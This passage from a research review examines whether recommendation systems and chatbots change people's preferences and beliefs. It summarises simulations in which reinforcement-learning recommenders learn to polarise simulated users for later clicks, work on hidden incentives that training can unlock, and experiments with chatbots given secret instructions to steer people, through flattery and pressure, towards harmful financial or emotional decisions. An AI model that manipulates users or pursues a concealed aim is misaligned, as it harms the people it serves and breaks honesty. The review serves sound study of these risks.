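In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that recommendation systems can gain by changing what people want. He wrote that the solution for an algorithm that maximises clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to show people things they already like. He argued that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm learns to make people more extreme, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

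A blog post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes the passage and asks for evidence of the claim, especially empirical evidence. According to the post, a sophisticated enough system could do this, but existing ones probably don't. It argues that making a person more predictable is hard, so any gain would probably be too small to distinguish from noise, and that matching items to people's existing tastes would bring in far more clicks. It also distinguishes new preferences from new information, since someone who discovers a YouTube channel may watch dozens of its videos without having acquired a new taste. Three years after the book, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences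 occurs in practice.

Russell's argument also holds only if the system optimises for more than the next click. Otherwise, the system gains nothing from a user who will be more predictable next month. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, therefore treat his worry as one about reinforcement learning, which can give a system credit for later clicks.

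### A ten-day example

Suppose an app can follow one of two policies with a user (the numbers are invented). Policy A shows gardening videos, which the user already likes, and gets 0.5 clicks a day, or 5 over ten days. Policy B shows videos of neighbours quarrelling. The user clicks only 0.3 times a day for the first three days, but comes to like them and clicks 0.9 times a day for the remaining seven. Policy B gets 0.9 + 6.3 = 7.2 clicks.

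A short-sighted ranker compares 0.5 with 0.3 on the first day and picks A. It makes the same choice every day, so it never reaches the point at which B gets more clicks than A. A ranker that maximises clicks over all ten days picks B, which gets 0.6 fewer clicks than A at first and 2.8 more later. The ranker has to look at least five days ahead to choose B, because after four days B is still behind, by 1.8 clicks to 2.

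Engineers could subtract a penalty from B's total for shifting the user's preferences. Any penalty above 2.2 clicks would make the system choose A instead. With a penalty of 2.5, for example, B scores 4.7 against A's 5.

The example assumes that the shift always works. Suppose instead that it works on only some users, and that the app returns the others to gardening videos after three days. Policy B is then the better choice only if the shift works on more than about 21% of users (0.6 ÷ 2.8). This illustrates the blog post's doubt, since even a far-sighted system does better by leaving people's tastes alone if those tastes are hard to change.

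The same clicks could also occur if the user always liked quarrels and the app had not detected it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, explains how this can happen. A system that underestimates someone's interest in a category rarely shows it, so it collects few of the responses that would correct the mistake. A temporary campaign that promotes the category supplies those responses. The feed then changes because the system has a better estimate of the user's taste, which may not have changed.

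### Changing the audience

A system can also gain without changing anyone's tastes, by keeping some users and losing others. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, who stay for another round if they like a recommendation and leave if they don't. One category of content pleases the first type with probability 0.79 and the second with probability 0.81. The other category pleases them with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10. A short-sighted system picks the first category, which has the better average, and gets an average of 4.01 liked recommendations per user. Always showing the second category gets 9.55, because the first type stays for a long time, even though most of the second type leave.

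In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied both kinds of change. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. If engineers score a recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks, it can improve its score by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. An incentive is "hidden" if the training method keeps the learner from acting on it. The researchers wanted to know whether a seemingly harmless change to the training could lead the learner to act on it.

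Their simplest test was a repeated game in which a learner either cooperates or defects. Defecting gains half a point in the current round but loses a whole point in the next. The researchers set the learners to value only the current round, so they should have defected, and ordinary ones did. Then the researchers added an outer layer of training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. None had been designed to look ahead, but the outer layer favoured those that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Even without the outer layer, one standard reinforcement-learning method kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although its settings gave the future no weight.

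The next experiment simulated a news site. Showing an article always increased the user's interest in its topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Some shift was therefore certain, and the experiment measured whether the outer layer added to it. Over 20 runs, the outer layer made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and typically ended up as a single type. The extra shift appeared only with learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not detect the benefit of shifting users. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused, largely fixed the problem in the game but not on the news site.

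Real companies may also have an outer layer of selection. If a company tests several rankers for two months and keeps the one that retains the most users, it is selecting for later results, even if each ranker predicts only the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not study A/B tests, but their results suggest that checking a ranker's stated objective is not enough, because the way a company chooses between rankers also matters.

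### Pushing simulated users to extremes

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" to describe a system manipulating people's opinions to increase their long-term engagement. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The platform has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Her interests are not in the data, yet they affect the clicks that the system counts as reward. Since recommendations can also change those interests, the system may have an incentive to do so. It can learn this by trial and error, without an explicit model of what Alice thinks.

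Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits this incentive if it would have learned to recommend something different in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. Programmers can create that world in a simulation but not with real users, so the definition is hard to apply to a real platform.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, software recommends 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Each post from the opposing side makes the user more likely to click on posts from their own side later, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule, which they describe as greatly simplified, on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

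The software learned a strategy with three phases. It first showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts, which helped identify what kind of users they were. In the second quarter of the sequence, it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrists what they already liked, since it could not shift their preferences. The same three phases appeared with simulated users who were not part of its training.

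Showing right-wing posts first could earn the system more clicks overall. At the starting rate, the "strong left" user would click on about 12 of 30 left-wing posts. If the right-wing posts pushed that rate all the way up to 75%, the user would click on about 11 of the last 15 posts alone.

However, a much cruder method earned similar totals. It chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the software kept settling on the harmful strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The similar totals also mean that a company in this position could avoid deliberate tampering and lose little. The comparison is imperfect because the random phase also shows users some opposing posts, which accidentally makes them slightly more extreme.

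Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, extended this work by simulating systems designed to change political beliefs, some to increase polarization and others to reduce it. Sparr states that the thesis is not meant to prove that such tampering is happening now.

### Forecasting a shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues proposed that companies estimate how a new ranker would change users' preferences before deploying it. Their method trains a model on records of what a platform has shown people and what those people chose. The model infers each person's current preferences and predicts their next choice. Engineers can then use it to simulate how users would respond over time to a ranker that no real user has encountered.

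The researchers used simulated users because they needed to know the true preferences to check the forecasts. These users gradually come to want whatever is convenient, given what they expect the feed to offer. For instance, it is convenient to like football if the feed is full of it. The simulation also makes users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so a ranker can get more engagement from them. Russell's argument requires this condition, and the researchers say they chose the setup so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive.

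To decide which preference shifts deserve suspicion, the paper compares them with "safe shifts", meaning changes the researchers are willing to trust. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other is how preferences would develop if the feed were random, which the paper calls "natural" preference shifts. Ideally, the baseline would come from people who could see and consider everything available, but no such people exist. Neither baseline settles which changes are morally acceptable.

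The scores below show how engaging users' chosen items were, judged first by the preferences users ended up with and then by those they would have had under each baseline.

| Ranker | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
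| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon ranker achieved the most engagement by showing users items they would originally have found worthless. When the researchers penalised departures from the two baselines, it kept users much closer to both. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, which took the ranker below the ordinary short-sighted one, and few companies would accept that voluntarily. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) had already shown the same trade-off in a mathematical model, where limiting a recommender's effect on opinions reduces the click rate it can achieve.

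Those scores assume perfect knowledge of how the users change. When the researchers used their learned model of those changes instead, the penalised system still scored higher than the unpenalised one, but the unpenalised system looked much safer than it was. Its three scores added up to 7.17 in the forecast, when the true total was 3.36. An engineer could use such a forecast to choose between two systems, but not to certify that either is harmless.

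### Understanding users or exploiting them

A new ranker may get more clicks because it fits users' preferences better or because it exploits a weakness in how they choose. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark to tell these apart. Simulated users first rate every item on its own, which establishes their favourites. The benchmark then trains a ranker, runs it on the same users, and records the click rate and the share of clicks that go to favourites. If the click rate rises while the favourites' share falls, the benchmark counts this as manipulation. For repeated visits, a separate measure from 0 to 1 tracks how far a user's list of favourites has moved from the original.

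One test offers a simulated user three ways to travel. The first is slow and cheap, the second is a little slower and more expensive than the first, and the third, which is the user's favourite, is fast and expensive. Nobody should want the second, but it makes the first look good by comparison, which psychologists call a decoy effect. When the favourite is at the top of the list, the average click rate is 25.6% and half the clicks go to the favourite. Moving the other two to the top raises the click rate to 26.4% but lowers the favourite's share to 24%.

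The favourite would lose clicks at the bottom of any list, so the researchers also replaced the decoy with a middling option. Moving the favourite down still cut its share, from 45% to 21%, but the overall click rate stayed at 26.6%. The extra clicks in the first case therefore came from the decoy.

Zhu and colleagues then compared a ranker that scores each option separately with one that re-ranks the whole list. After training on lists arranged to use the decoy, the second ranker got more clicks, and a smaller share of them went to favourites. Re-ranking is a normal stage in real feeds, so this finding does not depend on an unusual design. In the tests with repeated visits, models that took account of a user's recent behaviour produced larger shifts in preference. The researchers concluded in the preprint that a high click rate "does not mean" a better understanding of what users initially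 preferred. *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024), the journal version, uses the more defensible wording "does not necessarily mean".

The benchmark's idea of manipulation is too broad, because someone who discovers jazz through a music app and stops playing their old favourites would count as manipulated. The decoy test avoids this problem better than the preference-shift measure, since its users make worse choices without having learned anything new about the options.

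### Short-sighted systems and feedback loops

The decoy test involved no planning, so even a short-sighted system can exploit a weakness that produces a click now. Making a system short-sighted removes a reason to change users' tastes, but it can still change them by accident. In the ten-day example, suppose the quarrel videos earned 0.55 clicks on the first day instead of 0.3. A short-sighted ranker would choose them because 0.55 is more than 0.5, and the user would acquire the taste. The short-sighted ranker in Carroll's simulation also pushed users towards the more predictable preferences, though less strongly than the long-horizon one.

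Repetition can make such effects larger. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, describe a user who watches several anime clips. The system infers a stronger interest in anime and shows more of it, so the user clicks on more anime and the system learns from those clicks. Travel and science gradually disappear from the feed. The click record then cannot show whether the user lost interest in travel or stopped seeing it.

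The models described so far, apart from the churn example, date from 2018 to 2022 and used far simpler rankers than today's platforms. More recent simulations pay more attention to feedback loops and to how users respond. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), the outcome depends heavily on how users adjust their clicking. If they keep clicking at a fixed rate, the distribution of opinions in the population comes to closely resemble the distribution of recommendations. If they steadily click less, they keep their original opinions. Users who cut back whenever they notice themselves drifting end up fairly close to where they began, and are the most satisfied of the three groups. The earlier models mostly left out users who resist in this way.

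*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulated shoppers and found that feedback loops generally concentrate purchases on fewer items. Whether shoppers also became more alike depended on the recommender. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues ran a similar simulation of two years, using real purchase records from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They tested eight recommenders and varied how often users followed the recommendations, from never to always.

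At the end of the two years, people who followed recommendations more often had generally spread their consumption more evenly, especially on Last.fm. But on Amazon, users converged on the same popular items. With one recommender, inequality between items rose from 0.71 to 0.95, on a scale where 1 means a single item gets nearly all the purchases. When Barlacchi and colleagues instead tracked users over time, each person's consumption became less diverse, no matter how often they followed recommendations.

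The rates tested included zero, which suggests that the simulated users would have narrowed their consumption even without recommendations, so this result does not prove that algorithms narrow people's tastes. The simulation's design may explain the narrowing. When these users choose for themselves, 40% of the options they consider are things they have already consumed often, and habit alone can make consumption less diverse.

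Yang and colleagues replaced such fixed rules with language models. Each simulated shopper had a profile based on a real person's purchase history, chose one item per round, and periodically rewrote the profile to reflect its choices. The experiment ran for 15 rounds, with 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys and games. It compared two traditional recommenders with two that generate item codes, the approach YouTube uses to find candidate videos.

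The code-generating recommenders generally kept each shopper's recommendations more varied, though the codes could narrow to a smaller range. Codes based on which items people choose together caused more narrowing than codes based on content, and larger models preserved more variety. YouTube's codes draw on both kinds of information, so these results do not show what would happen there. The simulated shoppers also had to pick something in every round, whereas a real person who is bored can close the app.

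### What companies have disclosed

The incentive in these models matters most if real platforms train their systems on later engagement, as some do. Kuaishou fully launched a system that is rewarded for bringing users back sooner, and YouTube has tested reinforcement learning on live traffic. Pinterest now uses rewards for later engagement on several parts of its service, according to Wang and colleagues.

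*RecoMind* (2025) describes a test of reinforcement learning on a video platform, involving 40 million users. Compared with a system that optimized for only the next step, the reinforcement learning system increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. But it planned only within a single session, which leaves much less time to change anyone's tastes than the weeks or months that Russell's argument suggests.

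At Pinterest, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) tested a ranker that predicts whether people will come back to an image. Over about two months, with roughly 12 million users in each group, the ranker raised the number of active users by about 0.1% and clicks on images that people returned to by 0.95% to 1.42%. People may return to an image because they still want to cook the recipe it shows, so such a gain isn't in itself a sign of manipulation.

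*Impatient Bandits* (2025) says that recommendation systems in the industry still commonly predict whether a user will briefly engage with each item and show the one that scores highest. It also describes an alternative that forecasts how strong a listening habit a user will form with a particular piece of content. Its designers hypothesized that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by encouraging such habits. They openly aimed to influence what people do later, though a habit of listening to a good podcast is not the kind of change Russell had in mind.

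These examples show that long-horizon training is used at scale and can increase engagement, but not how common it is, because not all companies publish their methods. The reported gains are in clicks, viewing and return visits, any of which could come from serving existing tastes better. The results do not show that a platform has made its users' preferences easier to satisfy, or that it tried to.

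The models show that a recommendation system could gain by changing its users' tastes if it is rewarded for later engagement and if those tastes change far enough, and quickly enough, to make up for the engagement lost early on. Companies' publications can help show whether the first condition holds. Simulations cannot establish the second, because their programmers decide how easily the simulated users change, so testing it requires experiments on people.

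## Controlled experiments with ratings, rankings and chatbots

Researchers have tested how easily real people change their minds by building their own recommendation systems, or imitations of well-known ones, and showing different versions to randomly assigned groups. These experiments are good at identifying causes, but they are less like everyday use because most participants are paid, use the system once and answer questions straight afterwards.

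### Predicted ratings

Some services predict how many stars a user will give a film or product and display the prediction. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, found that people tend to rate towards the displayed prediction, whether or not it is accurate. Participants re-rated films they had rated before. They mostly repeated their earlier rating when the system showed no prediction, but tended to move towards a prediction that was one point above or below it. Users could also detect systems that manipulated predictions, which may limit how much a dishonest company could influence ratings this way.

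Those users were remembering films they had seen, and memory is often vague. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) instead tested 206 people who had just watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most participants also saw the rating out of 5 that a recommender system had supposedly predicted they would give. The researchers had invented this number, which was either 1.5 or 4.5. Some people saw it before the episode and some afterwards. Others read that the system was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. The table gives the participants' average ratings.

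| Message and timing | Low prediction (1.5) | High prediction (4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message, before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| Ordinary message, after the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| "Early stage" message, before the episode | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode an average rating of 3.22. When the ordinary message appeared before the episode, people shown a high prediction rated it 0.70 points higher than people shown a low one, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from a number in front of them and do not move far enough away from it.

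The timing made no significant difference. A number shown after the episode can't change how much people enjoyed it, so the researchers think the anchoring happened while people were choosing an answer. That is less worrying than a change in taste. The "early stage" message reduced the gap to a statistically insignificant 0.25 points. People apparently gave the number more weight when they had more reason to trust it.

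In a second experiment, 197 people used a working recommender that the researchers had trained on ratings from the first experiment. One group saw its true predictions, two others saw predictions raised or lowered by 1.5 points, and a fourth saw no predictions. On average, people who saw a raised prediction rated their programme 0.40 points above the true one, and people who saw a lowered prediction rated it 0.12 points below. Seeing the true prediction had no detectable effect, since people who saw it rated their programme 0.13 points above it, and people who saw no prediction rated theirs 0.14 points above.

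A third experiment asked 61 people to rate jokes next to predictions that the researchers had altered by different amounts. Each point of distortion moved the ratings by about 0.35 points. The effect varied a great deal from person to person, and at least one person's ratings tended to move in the opposite direction.

Distorted ratings also affect the system, because it learns from them. Suppose someone would have given a joke 3 stars, but the system shows them a prediction of 4. At the average rate, the person reports 3.35. The system then records an error of 0.65 instead of 1, so it looks more accurate than it is, and it trains on a rating that its own prediction influenced.

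Participants risk no money when they rate something, so they may not have thought hard about their ratings. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018) reports three experiments in which people named the price they would pay for digital songs. Higher predicted ratings led people to offer more, even when they had to listen to the song immediately beforehand. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) puts the increase at almost 20% for each extra star, while the University of Minnesota's Carlson School put it at 10–15%. For a 50-cent song, these estimates amount to between 5 and 10 cents.

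*The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes an earlier field experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, in which recommendations changed users' beliefs about films they had not seen. Those beliefs predicted what users would watch. This is a change of belief, but one that people want from a recommendation.

The anchoring results probably do not carry over to most social feeds, which don't tell users how much they will like each post. In experiments described in Adomavicius and colleagues' 2022 overview, lists of top recommendations had no detectable effect on later ratings unless they displayed predicted scores. The bias seems to come mainly from seeing the predicted score. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying predictions, and none eliminated the bias, although graphical displays reduced it.

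*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) is the later journal version of the sitcom and joke experiments. An invented rating that a company presents as a personal prediction would be manipulative for much the same reasons as the false scarcity notice on Lena's app. An honest prediction is harder to object to, especially since the honest predictions in the second experiment didn't change people's ratings.

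### Search results and news rankings

The order of a list can influence people without any false statement, because they pay most attention to the top. In five experiments published in 2015, the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested this with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read about election candidates on a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same pages, but the researchers put pages favouring one candidate first for some people and pages favouring a rival first for others. Biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and the researchers could disguise the bias so that people showed no awareness of it.

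That percentage measures the relative growth in a candidate's support. If 50 of 100 voters favoured a candidate before searching and 60 did afterwards, the shift is 20%, although only 10 of the 100 changed their answer. Many of the American participants were judging candidates in an Australian election, whom they knew very little about. People with few existing opinions depend heavily on whatever they read first, so the effect is probably smaller for well-known candidates.

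In a replication published in 2017, Epstein, Robertson and two co-authors found a shift of 39%. A warning that the ranking was biased reduced it to 22%, and a more detailed warning to 14%. The researchers eliminated the effect only by alternating between results that favoured each candidate. Many people were therefore still influenced by the order when they knew it was biased, which counts against the view that manipulation has to be hidden.

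In those experiments the researchers fixed the order themselves, but on a real platform it depends partly on what earlier users did. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied this feedback loop with two groups of American participants.

The first group, of 432 people, saw lists of ten articles in random order. All ten articles in a list covered the same event, and their publishers ranged from the far left to the far right. The topics were immigration, climate change, vaccination and gender policies. Participants clicked on one article in each list and said whether they would like or share it on social media. Three habits emerged:

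- Each step up the list made an article about 9% more likely to attract a click. Over ten places this adds up, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to get a click as the bottom one, other things being equal.
- People preferred articles from their own side. Those with strong views chose an article matching their exact position about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, and centrists about twice as often.
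- People with strong views said they would like or share about half of the articles they opened. For everyone else the figure was 30–40%.

The second experiment let these habits affect the ranking. Its 1,534 participants arrived one after another and saw lists that earlier participants had shaped. In the neutral version, everyone shared one list and an article gained one point for each click. In the other version, an article gained 101 points if the person who clicked also liked or shared it, and left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers had separate lists, each affected only by its own group. The table shows each kind of article's average final position, with 1 as the top of the list.

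| Publisher's position | Neutral version, all readers | Engagement version, left-leaning readers | Engagement version, right-leaning readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Moderate left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Moderate right | 6.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Far right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 3.2 |

Nobody had programmed the system to prefer extreme articles, but the people most willing to like and share had the strongest views, so the articles they chose rose up the list. More moderate readers on the same side then saw those articles first. Clicks on the most extreme articles from a reader's own side increased by about 20% among both left- and right-leaning readers. Clicks on centrist news fell by 15–20%, and centrist readers' behavior hardly changed.

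The researchers changed two things at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rewarding likes from the effect of giving each group its own list. Their simulations suggest that the separate lists mattered more. The experiment counted a like as a hundred extra clicks, which is a very strong reward, though smaller rewards pushed the simulated results in the same direction. The results also varied by topic. Extreme reading did not increase significantly on climate change, and the gap between left- and right-leaning readers did not increase on gender policies. Each topic had only three separate runs of each version, which is too few to test the difference between versions by comparing whole runs.

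More importantly, D'Ignazi and colleagues measured clicks and did not ask whether anyone's opinions had changed.

### An imitation of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, measured opinions as well as viewing. They built a video site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real recommendations collected from there. Their four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage involved 8,883 people in total.

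The researchers tested two popular theories. According to the "filter bubble" theory, a system keeps showing people videos similar to those they have already watched. According to the "rabbit hole" theory, the videos also become more extreme over time.

To test the first theory, the researchers surveyed participants about their political views and had them return a week later. Participants started with a randomly assigned video, then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations. In the balanced version, two of the four shared the viewpoint of the video just watched, compared with three in the slanted version. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to Penn CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* (2025), and took another survey after five videos. To test the rabbit hole theory, the researchers removed the choice and assigned people sequences of videos that either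 stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

The recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed. They had no substantial effect on policy opinions, hostility towards the other party or trust in the media. The opening video did influence people with moderate views, so the surveys could detect a change in opinion. This makes the lack of an effect from the recommendations more convincing.

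But the two versions may have differed too little to matter. Over four choices, a person choosing at random would stay with the previous video's viewpoint an average of three times under the slanted system and twice under the balanced one. Liu and colleagues describe the slanted version as dramatically more slanted than YouTube's actual system, which suggests that the real system would have even less effect in a single sitting. They do not rule out effects from months of viewing, or on a small group of vulnerable people. They note that earlier versions of YouTube's system may have radicalised people before the company changed it.

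The search experiments found large shifts and the video experiments found almost none. One likely reason is that people searching for an unfamiliar candidate have few opinions about them, whereas most Americans have heard the arguments about guns many times. Another difference is that the search experiments asked undecided voters to choose between two candidates, and a small influence can change that choice without changing much else the voter thinks.

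### Chatbots that argue

A feed can only choose among existing items, but a chatbot can write a new argument for each person and answer objections. In December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a set of experiments in *Science* in which 76,977 British adults talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about strategy made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. More than a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

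The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence. But the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, since a model that has learned to produce many convincing claims may produce false ones too.

Hause Lin and colleagues, writing in *Nature* the same month, tested chatbots before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. These chatbots also relied mainly on facts and evidence, and became less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use any. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

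Much of this influence looks like rational persuasion. Someone who changes their mind because of an accurate figure about hospital waiting times has not obviously been wronged, even if a machine supplied it. False claims are different because they give people bad reasons that look like good ones. On Klenk's account, even accurate arguments would be manipulative if they came from a model trained only to persuade. That seems too strict for a reader who wants to know whether the conversation left people better or worse informed. A practical way to find out is to check the claims, as Hackenburg's team did with hundreds of thousands.

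### Advisers with a hidden aim

Checking facts is not enough if a chatbot has a hidden objective. Sabour and colleagues found that chatbots with hidden objectives could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without instructions about which tactics to use. Shen and colleagues found that chatbots with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs in the short term in everyday advice conversations, and that harmful incentives produced the largest changes. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) adapted the chatbot from Shen's study to test a defence in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*.

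The 488 participants, all in the United States, rated how true eight statements were on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then picked a topic they had rated low with little confidence, and exchanged seven to ten messages about it with the chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to lead them towards a harmful conclusion. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. It could use tactics such as flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority.

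After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small label appeared under replies in which the chatbot had used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could open these replies to see the phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, an explanation of its possible effect on them and the hidden incentive behind it. The other 250 used the same chatbot without the notice, labels or explanations.

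Without the disclosures, people moved 15.3 points on average towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points (78% less) with them. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their answers, so the people whom the chatbot misled also tended to feel surer. People without the disclosures rated the chatbot's intentions more favourably, at 5.0 out of 7 compared with 3.5.

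Concealment seems to have mattered a great deal, since exposing the chatbot's aims and methods removed most of its influence. But the disclosures combined a general warning, the names of the tactics and an explanation of the motive, and the experiment does not show which of these helped. It also had no group that talked to an open advocate making the same case, so it does not show how much of the 15.3 points came from the arguments and how much from hiding the aim. No one tested the labels with an honest chatbot, so they might also put people off good advice.

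Few people confronted the chatbot even when the labels were visible. People went along without resistance in about 40% of their messages and questioned its motives or accused it of manipulation in fewer than 5%. They more often disputed an argument or asked for something different, as when one person wrote, "could you stop pushing the paid apps". People who went along more often also moved further towards the chatbot's goal, but this is only a correlation. They may have gone along because they already found the advice convincing.

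The labels would be difficult to offer outside an experiment. Smith and colleagues took them from the chatbot's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. Labelling a commercial chatbot's replies would require software that detects tactics from the text alone. Smith and colleagues tested an AI classifier on 100 replies that two researchers had also labelled. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier's agreement with the two researchers was only 0.01 to 0.11. The researchers' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49, so part of the difficulty is that people do not reliably agree on which sentences are manipulative.

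### From one session to months of use

Most of these measurements come from a single session, and repeated use could make the effects much larger or barely change them. Suppose a day's use of an app moves someone's opinion by 1 point on a 100-point scale. If four-fifths of any accumulated change fades by the next day, daily use will never move the person more than 1.25 points. If only a twentieth fades, the change builds up towards 20 points. An experiment that ends after the first day would find 1 point in both cases. Adomavicius and colleagues say that little research has examined whether the effects of predicted ratings last a day or a week.

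Reasonable choices in study design also affect the size of an effect. Smith and colleagues wanted a reasonable chance of detecting a benefit from their labels, so they used the eight statements on which Shen's chatbot had changed beliefs the most, then steered people towards topics they were unsure about. The 15.3-point shift is therefore probably larger than the same chatbot would produce across all the subjects people ask about. D'Ignazi and colleagues required every participant to open a political article, but on a phone many people would scroll past all ten. On the other hand, real platforms can use years of records about each user and learn from far more than one like or share per article.

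An experiment with an invented system also cannot reproduce the other influences in a person's life, such as an argument with a relative, an opposing advertisement or boredom with the subject. To measure a feed's effect amid these influences, researchers have to change the feeds people already use and follow those people for weeks.

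## Experiments on live platforms

Researchers can change the feeds people already use in two ways. They can work with the company that runs the platform, which can alter the ranking on its own servers for tens of thousands of people on any device, but few companies let outsiders take part. They can also pay people to change a setting or install a browser extension, a small program that rearranges a page before the user sees it. This doesn't require the company's permission, but extensions generally work only on computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

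The best-known experiments seem to contradict each other, largely because they changed and measured different things. Large changes to Facebook feeds in 2020 had no detectable effect on political attitudes. On X, switching on the algorithmic feed in 2023 moved people's opinions to the right, and ranking hostile posts lower in 2024 made people feel slightly warmer towards the other party.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

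Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics and employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, altered the feeds of users who had agreed to take part in research. The academics took no payment from Meta, and the company could not block publication of any result. The experiments lasted about three months and tested algorithms that are now six years old. The papers appeared in 2023.

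Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, switched randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer posts that were uncivil or contained slurs. Yet they reported no significant change in affective polarization, positions on issues or political knowledge, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works.

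In a companion experiment, *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (2023), the same team removed all reshared posts (posts that one user passes on from another) from people's feeds. People then saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked less. They also knew less about the news, but their opinions, including which side they favoured, did not detectably change.

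The third experiment tested the popular idea that "echo chambers" polarize people. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) used Facebook's estimates of each user's political leaning. For conservative users, they ranked everything from conservative friends and from groups and Pages with conservative audiences lower, and they did the equivalent for liberals. They included family photographs as well as political posts, because posts of all kinds can remind people which side they belong to.

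Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw. Sources with no clear leaning made up most of the difference, and content from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%. People in the treated group partly compensated by reacting at a higher rate to the like-minded posts they still saw.

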